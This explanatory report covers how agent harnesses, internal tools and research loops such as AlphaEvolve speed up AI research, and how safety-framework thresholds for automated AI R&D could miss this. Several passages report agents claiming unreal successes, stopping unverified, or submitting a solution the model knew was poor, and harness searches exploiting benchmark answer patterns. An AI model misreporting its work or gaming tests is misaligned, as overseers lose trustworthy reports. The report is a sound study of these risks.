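# How agent harnesses and internal tools speed up AI research between model releases

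## Models, harnesses and the thresholds for automated AI research

AI research automation means AI systems doing work that AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An AI system can do part of any of these steps without doing all of it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report from an expert workshop, in *When AI Builds AI*, that the leading AI companies already use their best models, often before releasing them to the public, to help build better ones.

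How much AI research a model can take over depends partly on the model and partly on the software, documents and habits around it. Companies train new models months apart, but they can change the rest on any day.

A model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function from a context to an output. The context can be text, images or video. The weights store nothing from one call to the next, so a model can use the results of last week's experiments only if they are included in its input. New weights make a new model, whether the company sells access to it or keeps it in-house. Even a short round of extra training on a company's own code therefore produces a new model.

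### One fault, investigated twice

One ordinary research chore is finding out why the training loss has jumped. Training a language model means adjusting its weights so that it gets a little better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The training loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and in a healthy run it falls steeply and then slowly. A jump may mean that the adjustments are too large, part of the data is corrupt, a colleague changed the code, or a machine is failing, and the loss curve alone seldom shows which. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built at Amazon for checking training runs, points out that a fault can show up far from its source, or go unnoticed while the loss keeps falling.

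Suppose an engineer first asks about the jump in a bare chat model that has no access to anything else. The model returns a list of common causes, with a check for each. Even if the list is excellent, the engineer has to run the checks one by one and paste in each output, which takes up most of the elapsed time. Unless the engineer mentions it, the model also can't take into account that a colleague ruled out the top cause a month ago. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes roughly this stage at the company between 2023 and 2025, when staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot into their editors.

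In a second setup, the same model, with the same weights, has read access to the run's logs, an isolated computer on which it can run code, and the team's notes on earlier faults. A program sends it the engineer's request and a description of these tools. The model outputs a command, such as one to plot the training loss beside the validation loss (the loss on text held back from training). The program runs the command, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. In this example, the training loss has jumped while the validation loss has stayed flat, which suggests a change in the data rather than a damaged model. The model then searches recent code changes for anything that touches data and opens the notes, which record that a formula that needs little computation decides the order of the training examples. It runs a short script to test whether neighbouring examples end up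 in the same batch, and they do. The engineer receives the diagnosis with the evidence and decides whether to stop the run.

The fault is a real one, though the published account describes a team's own detective work and not an agent's. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, saw its training loss shift to a new level near step 190,000 of a run and never recover, while the validation loss did not move. Its data loader picked examples with the formula p(x) = (ax + b) mod N, where N is the length of the dataset and a shares no factor with N. This is a legitimate shuffle in the sense that every example comes up exactly once. The trouble is that consecutive picks always land exactly a places apart. If a were 3, a batch of 8,192 examples would come from a strip of fewer than 25,000 neighbours, and where neighbours resemble each other the whole batch would be much the same kind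 of text. The team switched to a Feistel permutation, which scrambles the digits of each index over several rounds, and restarted from an earlier point. The shift did not come back. (They replaced some of the maths data in the same restart, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but the mechanism fits.)

Earlier in the same run, the loss had jumped for different reasons. The team capped the size of the gradients (the signals that show which way to adjust the weights), then limited the size of the updates, then skipped suspicious steps. They rebuilt the internal state of the optimiser, the algorithm that applies the updates, then tried another optimiser. The spikes kept returning until the team changed the design of the network's attention layers. Capping gradients is standard practice, so a chat model would probably propose it early. Notes in the model's context would show that this fix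 had already failed.

At least one team has used agents in this way on a full training run. *No Second Run* (2026), from a group at SII and Xinxu AI, describes a shared store of the run's internal measurements, changes to settings and code, test results, and a record of what had failed and why. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, and in one trial run a couple of layers spread the load very unevenly. Agents searched more than 130 versions of the code and 106 settings, and narrowed the cause to a rewritten balancing penalty and its interaction with the optimiser. The group then changed several settings at once, which reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. For faults in the data, people chose what to investigate first and approved every fix.

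The model's weights still matter. Access to logs helps only if the model can work out what a flat validation loss implies, and a much weaker model could not do that with the same files.

### What the terms cover

The program in the second version of the story is a harness, the software around a model that builds its prompts, gives it tools, runs its actions and decides when it stops. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), a system must meet four requirements to count as one. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation. It must give the model tools for perceiving and changing something outside itself. It must manage what enters and leaves the model's limited context. And it must contain at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions or reporting accurately, because a model that hits an obstacle may report a success that never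 happened. In the loss example, that control could be a script that reruns the batch test after the fix. The Amazon system described by Wen and colleagues goes further. An agent chooses which checks to run, but fixed rules decide whether each one passes. A second agent rebuilds every finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer confirms it.

An agent is a model running inside a harness and taking many steps towards a goal. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) states explicitly that a language model alone is not an agent, because it lacks tools to act with and a memory that carries over between calls. A test of an agent therefore evaluates the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* acknowledges. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools exist, how the context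 is compressed or when the loop ends, and so change the agent's behaviour considerably while the model stays the same.

The terminology is unsettled. Anthropic uses "scaffold" as another word for harness, whereas Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The distinction doesn't affect what can change between releases, since both are text and ordinary software that a company can edit without training anything. An evaluation harness is a different kind of software, which runs a system through a set of test tasks and grades the results.

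Internal tooling is the software, documentation, search systems and test infrastructure that a company builds for its own staff and agents. The shared store in *No Second Run* and Amazon's set of checks are both examples. Some tools, such as search, can belong to both the internal tooling and the harness, but the two can improve separately. For example, a company can buy a harness that thousands of others use and still have far better notes for its agents to read.

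### Four changes that need no new weights

A tooling gain is an increase in useful output that comes from changing the harness, internal tools or workflow while the model stays the same. Companies can get one in four ways.

Between model releases, researchers can change the harness. For example, a better rule for compressing old log output may keep a crucial line in the agent's context at the fortieth step, when a worse rule would have discarded it.

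Researchers can change the tools and what the model can retrieve without changing the harness. For example, they might give the model access to the code history or write down why an earlier run failed.

They can change how many agents run and for how long. For example, ten agents can each check one of ten suspected causes, which a single agent would have to check in turn. Running more agents, or running them for longer, uses computing power that training experiments also need, so this change takes more resources than the other three.

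They can also change how people work. An engineer who approves every command gets a different amount out of an agent than one who hands over an incident and reads the diagnosis later. The workflow also limits the value of the other changes, because running ten agents may not save time if one person has to review all ten diagnoses. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as its models write it.

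Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises what one researcher produces in a given time. If finding faults takes a tenth of an engineer's week and an agent takes over all of it, the engineer's output rises by about 11 per cent (1 ÷ 0.9), assuming the freed hours go to equally useful work. The size of the uplift depends on what counts as output. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, on the tasks they choose now that they have it, and in the value of what they produce. An engineer with an agent may take an hour to build a dashboard that would once have taken a week. That is a very large uplift on a new task, but the uplift in value is close to zero if the dashboard wasn't much needed.

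Pace of progress is the speed at which a company's models improve, relative to a stated earlier period. It need not rise in step with researcher uplift. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explains that the speed of research depends on computing power as well as labour, so a company's researchers could each produce twice as much while its models improve much less than twice as fast. For example, an agent can find the faulty shuffle in an hour, but the chips still limit how quickly the experiment can be rerun.

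### Why research automation has a threshold

Since 2023 AI developers have been publishing safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve, most of which rest on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards, such as better protection of the weights against theft or limits on who can use the model, or to a halt until the safeguards exist. The thresholds usually cover help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. At the end of 2025 the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic also covered automated AI research in some form. The wording varies, but the threshold is generally the point at which AI can do the work of expert researchers or speeds up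 a company's progress by some large factor.

Research automation is an odd member of that list because, unlike helping someone make a pathogen, finding a bad data shuffle is not harmful in itself. The worry is that faster research brings every other dangerous ability forward and leaves people less time to notice and respond. Toner and colleagues add that the more of the work AI does, the less of it any human follows closely. Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may speed up less than the rest, because safety is harder to measure. An agent can try things until a training loss falls, but there is no comparable measure of whether a model is hiding its misbehaviour. In the bad case, safeguards that suited one generation of models are still in place when a far more capable generation is running.

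Some observers do not expect this and see AI tools as another step in the progression from machine code to modern programming languages. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe were split between those who expected rapid movement towards high automation and those who expected an early plateau. Scarce computing power is a serious reason for doubt. Chan and colleagues note that automation could also make oversight easier, because agents, unlike most people, leave detailed logs of their work. Still, the workshop participants broadly agreed that extreme acceleration is possible and warrants preparation now. Because a threshold triggers a response only if it is crossed, people who disagree about the odds of acceleration can still agree to set one.

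A threshold for automated AI research is useless if a company doesn't notice crossing it, and such a threshold is easy to miss. Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside. The company itself could be slow to notice if the speed-up came from hundreds of small software improvements, none of which stood out.

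Developers have mostly assessed AI research automation when a new model arrives. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set out how the company would assess each new model, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. As Kwa notes, Anthropic used a system card, the document a developer publishes about a particular model, to report its April 2026 judgement of how far AI had sped up the company's progress. But METR found that policies typically provide for evaluation after deployment too, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much their staff produce and how they use agents. Neither company has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

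A company might launch a model in March and assess it then. By September the weights would be the same, but the harness could be better, the notes searchable, and fifty agents running overnight where one engineer used to paste in log files. Most frameworks that METR examined state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. To anticipate September's abilities, the testers in March would have to draw out what the model could do with a harness that nobody has written yet, and it is far from obvious that they can. How much can such changes speed up AI research before the next model appears, and would an assessment at launch detect the speedup?

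## How a harness raises what a fixed model can do

A harness doesn't change the model's weights, so any gain must come from what the model reads and what happens to its output. The simplest harness only combines a question with some material and returns the answer (Xu, Du and colleagues, *Work Agents*, 2026). An agent's harness does this repeatedly and acts on the world between model calls.

### One turn of the loop

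The agent tracing the jump in training loss, now forty steps into its search, can fail in ways that have little to do with how well the model reasons. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) matches the parts of an agent's loop to the failures they prevent, and most of those failures are of this kind.

A harness first builds the model's input. After forty steps, the accumulated plots, file listings and log output may no longer fit. The usual fix is compaction, which keeps the instructions and the latest steps in full and shortens older output, for example to its first and last lines. In a small experiment, Shah and Kathrotia started with a harness that never compacted output and allowed twelve turns per task. It solved 2 of 40 programming tasks, because most runs spent all twelve turns re-reading long files.

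The harness then calls the model, which usually replies with a command. But a model that reasons at length before answering can use up its allowance of tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) and return no command. The harness can detect the empty turn, summarise the unfinished reasoning and ask the model to continue.

Small mismatches between the model and the harness do a lot of damage when the harness runs an action. If every command starts in a fresh shell, a program the agent installed at step 12 may be missing from the search path at step 13, and the agent may install it again. An editing tool may reject a correct fix because the model formatted it slightly wrong. A harness can reduce these failures by carrying settings over from one command to the next, or by accepting edits in a format the model gets right more often.

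Next, the harness returns the result to the model. A test run that prints 50,000 lines would crowd out everything else, so the harness has to shorten the output while keeping the one line that names the error. Two sensible changes to a harness can conflict here. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of a new output filter that removes the error trace a new check needs to read.

Then comes the check. Agents often stop too early, and Shah and Kathrotia report that blocking unverified exits consistently brings some of the largest jumps in solve rates. Telling the model not to stop early is much weaker. In their experiment an automatic optimiser wrote a rules file whose opening rule forbade finishing with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from a code repository that the optimiser had not worked on, the share of runs that stopped unverified rose from 15 to 30 per cent. When code in the harness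 refused the exit, the share fell to zero. (Twenty tasks is very few, but the result fits de Macedo's requirement of a control that does not rely on the model.)

Finally, the harness has to detect when an agent is stuck, for example repeating a failing command or switching back and forth between two broken edits. It can count these repeats and insert a message telling the model to change its approach, and a limit on turns ends the run if that doesn't help. The limit is hard to set because a low one cuts off runs that would have succeeded and a high one wastes compute on many that fail anyway.

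None of this helps a model that cannot work out what a flat validation loss implies. Shah and Kathrotia suggest a way to tell whether a failure comes from the harness or the model. The harness is at fault if the model's reasoning names the right fix, or any retry succeeds, but the run fails because a tool rejected the edit or the context lost a fact. The model is the limit if the tools work, the facts stay in context, and every attempt still fails on the substance. In that case, they recommend leaving the harness as it is.

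### The expected score and pass@k

Let M be the model and H the harness. On a task x the two together produce a trajectory τ, the full record of messages, actions and results. A grader gives the trajectory a score r(τ, x), usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected task score is

J(M, H) = E[r(τ, x)],

which is the average over tasks and over the luck of each run. Improving a harness means keeping M fixed and searching for the H that makes J(M, H) as large as possible. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, and Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, both set the problem up this way.

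The best harness for one model may not suit another. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out errands across simulated apps, using a harness that an automatic procedure had improved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 75.0 to 91.1 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 96.4 to 94.6 per cent.

J is also an average, and it hides a difference that matters a great deal for research. Suppose a model solves a certain task in one attempt out of ten. A better harness could make it succeed four times out of ten, which is a fourfold gain. But anyone who could afford sixteen attempts would probably have had a solution already. The measure that shows this is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

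pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.87 | above 0.999 |

Raising a model's chance of solving a task from p = 0.1 to p = 0.4 is elicitation, which means getting more reliable performance out of an ability the model already has. Expansion raises p above zero on a task that the same model could not solve before, however many times it tried.

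Elicitation can still help a lot. Raising the success rate of a single attempt, p, from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the average number of attempts per success from ten to two and a half, which saves three quarters of the computing. Also, pass@k is a useful measure only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. If the task is to make a training script run faster, an engineer can time sixteen attempts and keep the fastest. But sixteen attempts to explain why the loss jumped may give sixteen plausible diagnoses for an engineer to read, so the success rate of a single attempt is what matters.

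The ranking of two harnesses on a benchmark can flip as the number of attempts per task (k) grows. If one harness always solves the same half of the tasks and none of the others, while another has an independent 30 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt, the first leads by 0.50 to 0.30 with one attempt. With two attempts, the second is slightly ahead (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), and with sixteen it solves nearly every task.

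Researchers can estimate pass@k for different values of k from one set of runs. They run each task n times, count the c successes, and compute the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n include at least one success. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 10 runs, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

### Elicitation or expansion

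Kim and colleagues applied this test to harnesses that an automatic search had optimised for a fixed model. They compared each one with the original harness and with a stronger system that also used the original harness. The stronger system was either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning effort. They ran every task 64 times on benchmarks where the model only answers a prompt, and 128 times on benchmarks where it acts and gets results back.

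The reversal is clearest on LawBench, where the task is to name the criminal charges that fit a described case. Given one attempt, GPT-OSS-20B with the optimised harness beat GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times larger, by 16.05 percentage points. The lead was gone by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 attempts the small model had solved 56 per cent of the cases and the large one 60 per cent.

The comparison with the small model's original harness supports the same conclusion. The optimised harness scored 25.14 points higher with one attempt and 3 points higher with 64. Of the 100 test cases, the original harness had solved 53 at least once. The optimised harness solved 49 of those, missed the other 4 and solved 7 new ones. The 49 cases that both solved accounted for 21.02 of the 25.14 points, so the gain was mostly elicitation, with a little expansion that the 4 missed cases partly cancelled.

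HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. One question depended on a fact from the page on George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched twice, but its second query only restated the question, and it never retrieved Litto's page in 128 runs. The optimised harness used the second search to look up the entity that the first had identified. It retrieved the page in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

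Zero successes in 128 runs does not prove that p is zero, since a task with a 1 per cent chance of success would show the same result more than a quarter of the time. In this case, though, the model could not succeed because it cannot use a page it never sees, and the search engine had no reason to return that page for that query. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why optimised harnesses kept up better with the stronger systems on tasks that involve acting. A harness can only rearrange a fixed input, but when the model acts, the harness can change what the model finds out next.

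The results on hard tasks are less encouraging. On the hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 70.73 per cent within 128 attempts in the original harness. It solved between 70.73 and 73.17 per cent in the two optimised harnesses that the search selected, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.05 per cent in the original harness. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with a larger share of hard questions. Success at one attempt rose from 56.88 to 59.28 per cent, close to the larger model, but coverage at 128 attempts stayed at 73.17 per cent. The coverage figures are all multiples of 1/41, so the hard set probably holds about 41 questions and the remaining gap is about two of them, which is weak evidence for a general law. On hard AppWorld tasks, coverage did rise, from 82.54 per cent to between 88.89 and 92.06 per cent, although the best result only equalled that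 of the same model with high reasoning effort.

Some score gains from a harness don't reflect any increase in ability. Under HotpotQA's original exact-match grading, Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B because it answered in full sentences ("Marcy Playground was formed first") when the grader accepted only the two-word name. A harness that trimmed such answers to the name would raise the score without making the system more useful. Kim and colleagues changed the grader to accept full-sentence answers.

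### How an agent rewrites a harness

Engineers have long improved harnesses by reading failed runs and editing prompts and code. Agents can now do this work too. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model improved its own harness without help from a human engineer or a stronger model. The process started with a short prompt and basic file and shell tools, then repeated the following cycle.

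1. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system saves a trace of each run with the grader's verdict.
2. The system groups the failed runs. Two runs belong together only if they agree on what the grader finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour led to the rejection, and which general habit was behind it. Two runs may both end in a timeout, one because the agent repeated a command and the other because it started a huge download, and they need different repairs.
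3. The same model receives these groups, a record of behaviour worth preserving and a list of earlier edits. It proposes several different edits, each small and aimed at one cause of failure.
4. The system tests each edited harness on the tasks that supplied the traces and on a second set whose traces the model never sees.
5. It keeps an edit only if the number of solved tasks rises on at least one set and falls on neither. It merges the edits that pass and starts again from the new harness.

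The edits that were kept are small. One added an instruction for MiniMax M2.5 to create the required output file early and improve it later. Another interrupted the model after 50 tool calls with advice to summarise its evidence and choose the smallest remaining step. An edit for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B added a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged. In one run under the original harness, Qwen wrote the required script, failed several times to edit it and then deleted it, so the grader found nothing. Under the new harness, the tool error triggered a message that directed Qwen back to the missing file, and it completed the task.

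Zhang and colleagues tested three models on terminal tasks, software repairs and simulated apps. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed before and after.

| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 42.2 → 53.9 | 18.0 → 36.7 | 46.1 → 57.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 46.0 → 52.5 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 52.0 → 55.5 |
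| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 48.6 → 58.9 | 22.5 → 52.2 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

These are success rates for single attempts, so they don't separate elicitation from expansion. They are probably also somewhat too high, because results on the second set of tasks decide which edits are kept in each round. The model doesn't see those tasks, but an edit that does well on them by luck still stays in. For Terminal-Bench, the percentages imply a second set of only 21 tasks, each tried twice. Luck cannot easily explain GLM-5's 40 points on AppWorld, though.

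Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness imposes less structure and uses a stronger helper, a coding agent (Claude Code running Opus 4.6). The agent gets a folder with the source code, scores and raw traces of every harness tried so far, and decides what to read and change. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours, compared with the months between model releases.

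The raw traces mattered most. On a text-classification task, the median harness reached 34.6 per cent accuracy when the agent saw only code and scores, 34.9 when it also saw summaries of the failed runs, and 50.0 when it had access to the traces themselves. In another test, Meta-Harness searched with one model for a better way to look up solved examples for olympiad mathematics, and the method it found improved the results of five models. The average gain was 4.7 points over no lookup, but only 1.3 points over a standard keyword search.

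On the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2, Opus 4.6 passed 76.4 per cent in the harness that Meta-Harness found. In the other harnesses on the public leaderboard, the same model passed between 58.0 and 81.8 per cent, a spread that many would expect only between different models. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for their harness and to score it, as other teams on the leaderboard had done. They checked the harness for text copied from individual tasks and argued that splitting such a small benchmark would have weakened the search. Without a split, the score doesn't show how well the model would do in this harness on new tasks.

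### Where the gains come from

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) split the difference in score between an evolved harness and its starting point into three parts: the effect of extra computing, overfitting to the benchmark, and a remainder that might generalise. To measure the effect of extra computing, they run the original harness with as much computing as the evolved one uses, for instance by letting it answer ten times and take a majority vote. To measure overfitting, they have an agent search the evolved harness for tricks that work only on that benchmark. A person reviews the findings, the agent disables the tricks, and the resulting drop in score is the overfitted part. The remainder is an upper bound on the gain that generalises, because some tricks will escape notice.

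On LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, Meta-Harness raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by 51.4 points, or 18 more correct answers out of 35. Fourteen of those 18 gains disappeared when the harness's test-taking tricks were removed, two came from extra computing, and two remained after accounting for both. The main trick relied on a pattern in the answer options. In 21 of the 35 questions, one option stated that another option was true but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option that said so was always correct. Three different search methods found this pattern.

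In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the evolved harness for the smallest model reached 100 per cent success without ever calling the model. Its 503 lines of code contained a table of where 47 kinds of object tend to be and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. It also did very well on fresh games, so it would have looked like a success on a held-out test alone. Ding and colleagues suspect that the stronger model that wrote the code already had information about the benchmark.

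Of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting explained 54 per cent of the gain in these 21 and extra computing explained 14 per cent, which leaves at most about a third. The share left varied widely, however. On SWE-bench, the benchmark closest to a research engineer's daily work, at least 54 per cent of every significant gain remained, and in three of five cases all of it did. Even so, two of those three harnesses scored below the original on held-out tasks.

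Most of these experiments used a strong model to write a harness for a weaker one, so part of the gain may be the stronger model's knowledge written down as code. An AI company has no stronger model to do this for its best one. In three of the combinations, Opus 4.8 rewrote its own harness. It gained nothing on SWE-bench, its entire gain on LiveMath was overfitting, and extra computing explained three quarters of its gain on a test of creative association.

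A harness optimised on some datasets can do worse on others because its rules don't suit them. When Kim and colleagues moved their text-classification harness to three new datasets, its solve rate within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the plain harness's on every one. The optimised code chose a prompt based on the number and length of a dataset's labels. One prompt allowed several answers, which is right for criminal cases with several charges, but the code also chose it for a set of bank customers' questions where exactly one label is correct.

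### Plain retries and simple harnesses

A search for a better harness runs every task many times, so a fair baseline uses the same number of runs to attempt the tasks directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks, with three models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) and a budget of five runs per task. All methods started from a harness whose only tool was a shell.

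Without access to the tests, a single run solved 68.2 per cent of the tasks on average. When the model made five independent runs and picked the one it judged best, the figure rose to 72.3 per cent. Five rounds of harness evolution gave 67.4 per cent, slightly less than a single run. With access to the test results, repeated attempts that each built on the last solved 87.1 per cent of the tasks within five tries, against 79.0 per cent for harness evolution. Wang and colleagues also evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. It scored 63.2 per cent, the same as the original harness.

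This seems to conflict with the gains in *Self-Harness* on nearly the same benchmark. Part of the explanation is probably that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had more room to improve. It started at 18 per cent and failed in ways that a reminder can fix, whereas GPT-5.4 started above 75 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tasks strong models still fail on Terminal-Bench are beyond the models' abilities, and that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the others.

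Retries are no substitute for a better harness when every run hits the same obstacle. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, taking the best of three runs more than doubled the cost and still solved 2 of 40 tasks, because the context overflowed the same way each time. An optimiser that changed one part of the harness at a time, and kept only changes that passed validation, reached 16 of 40 with the same twelve-turn limit and less than half as many tokens per task as the original. Harness changes can therefore raise the score eightfold if the starting harness is bad enough.

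METR (2026) tested whether the harnesses that AI companies sell beat much simpler ones. METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. It normally uses two general-purpose harnesses of its own. ReAct takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Triframe asks for advice before every action, generates several candidate actions and runs the one that rates highest. In February 2026 METR compared ReAct with Anthropic's Claude Code, both running Opus 4.5, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex, both running GPT-5.

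Neither commercial harness was significantly better. When METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of them and Codex in 14.5 per cent. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. The transcripts suggest one reason, which is that companies build these products for users who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code submitted a solution that it had identified as poor at the last step of its plan.

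METR's result has limits, since its adapted versions of the two products were rough and both models date from 2025. It also concerns fully autonomous work, so it is weak evidence about an engineer who steers Claude Code all day. But it is consistent with the TerminalBench-2 leaderboard that Lee and colleagues reproduce, where Claude Code had the lowest score among harnesses running Opus 4.6. Once a harness has no serious defects, more engineering seems to add little on familiar kinds of tasks.

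Training may be one reason. Ye and colleagues used an evolved harness to correct a small model's actions, then trained the model on the corrected runs. Before this training, the model averaged 23.3 per cent across three benchmarks in a bare harness and 41.7 per cent in the evolved one. Afterwards, it averaged 44.3 per cent in the bare harness. If companies train their models on runs inside good harnesses, next year's models will keep some of this year's tooling gains even in a simple harness.

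The results were different on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Here the agent could rewrite its memory, instructions and tools during the game, and they compared it with a fixed harness allowed the same number of actions. Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 with the fixed harness to 77.5, on a scale that compares its efficiency with a human's, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game GPT-5.6 Terra went from 11.8 to 100. The agents wrote small programs for themselves, such as one that compares two frames of the game. The gains were smaller on a set of long strategy and simulation games, about 13 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4.

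Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to three features of the games: they are hard enough to leave room for improvement, they are unlike what the models have seen, and they return detailed feedback at every step. Some AI research has all three features. For example, an agent speeding up an unusual training script can measure the script's speed after every change. But an agent choosing next year's research direction may wait months to learn whether it chose well, and rewriting the harness's tools can't shorten that wait.

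## Research loops built around existing models

In a research loop, a program prompts a model to change some code, runs the changed code, scores and stores the result, and then prompts the model again with earlier attempts included. The automatic harness searches by Zhang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues work in much the same way, but they edit the agent's own instructions and tools, while a research loop edits the object of the research, such as a training script.

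### What a loop needs

The score has to come from a computer; otherwise the loop can run only as fast as somebody reads its results. It also has to measure what the researchers care about, because the loop keeps whatever raises the score.

Noise is a problem even when the loop optimizes the right score. Suppose scores from repeated runs of the same training script vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent, and an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect. The best of the 100 runs will score, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so one useless change will look about 0.5 per cent better, and the loop will keep it and build on it. The usual remedy is to retest the winning changes on data or a model that the loop has not used.

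Trials have to be short because most ideas fail. Suppose one idea in 35 works, which was roughly the rate in one of the cases below. At five minutes per trial, one machine can run 288 trials a day, which yield about eight improvements. At two hours per trial, it takes about three days to get one improvement, and at three weeks per trial, about two years. More machines help, but a three-week training run usually occupies a large cluster already.

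The loop also needs a record of past attempts because the model has no memory between calls. Without that record, the model tends to propose the same popular ideas repeatedly.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a loop that Google DeepMind built. A user supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes a function that returns one or more scores. In each round, the system draws a parent program and a few others from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits, tries the new program on a small test, moves it to harder tests if it does well, and stores it with its scores. The database keeps some weaker programs that differ from the leaders, because building only on the current best tends to lead to a dead end.

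Google already had both models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, supplied most of the candidates, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed a better one.

One of the problems was wasted capacity in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no further job can use those processors. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that ranks machines for each incoming job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The new rule gives the machine a priority of

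−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler prefers machines with a higher number. The last two terms are smallest when c equals m, so the rule favours machines whose free processors and memory the job would use up evenly. A job that would take half of each gets −3. A job that would take 10 per cent of the processors and 90 per cent of the memory gets about −10.

Google evolved the rule in a simulator and tested it on recent workloads that the loop had not used. It then deployed the rule on all its machines, where it recovers 0.7 per cent of total computing capacity on average. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the rule had been in production for more than a year. Gemini 2.0 came out in December 2024, so an older model must have written the rule.

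AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying big matrices, and the programs that do this on the chip, known as kernels, cut each matrix into tiles. The best tile size depends on the matrix shapes, the chip's memory and various details of the compiler. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the size, using measured running time on Google's own chips as the score. Half of the matrix shapes guided the search and the other half tested the result. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the one experts had written, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Those two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. The engineering effort fell much further, to days from "several months", according to Novikov and colleagues.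 (The announcement puts the earlier figure at weeks.)

The results for chips are more mixed. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip, but the ordinary design software later made the same saving independently. AlphaEvolve also made one configuration of FlashAttention, a widely used GPU kernel for the attention step in language models, 32 per cent faster. This reduces the computing needed to serve a finished model to users, but does not help with training.

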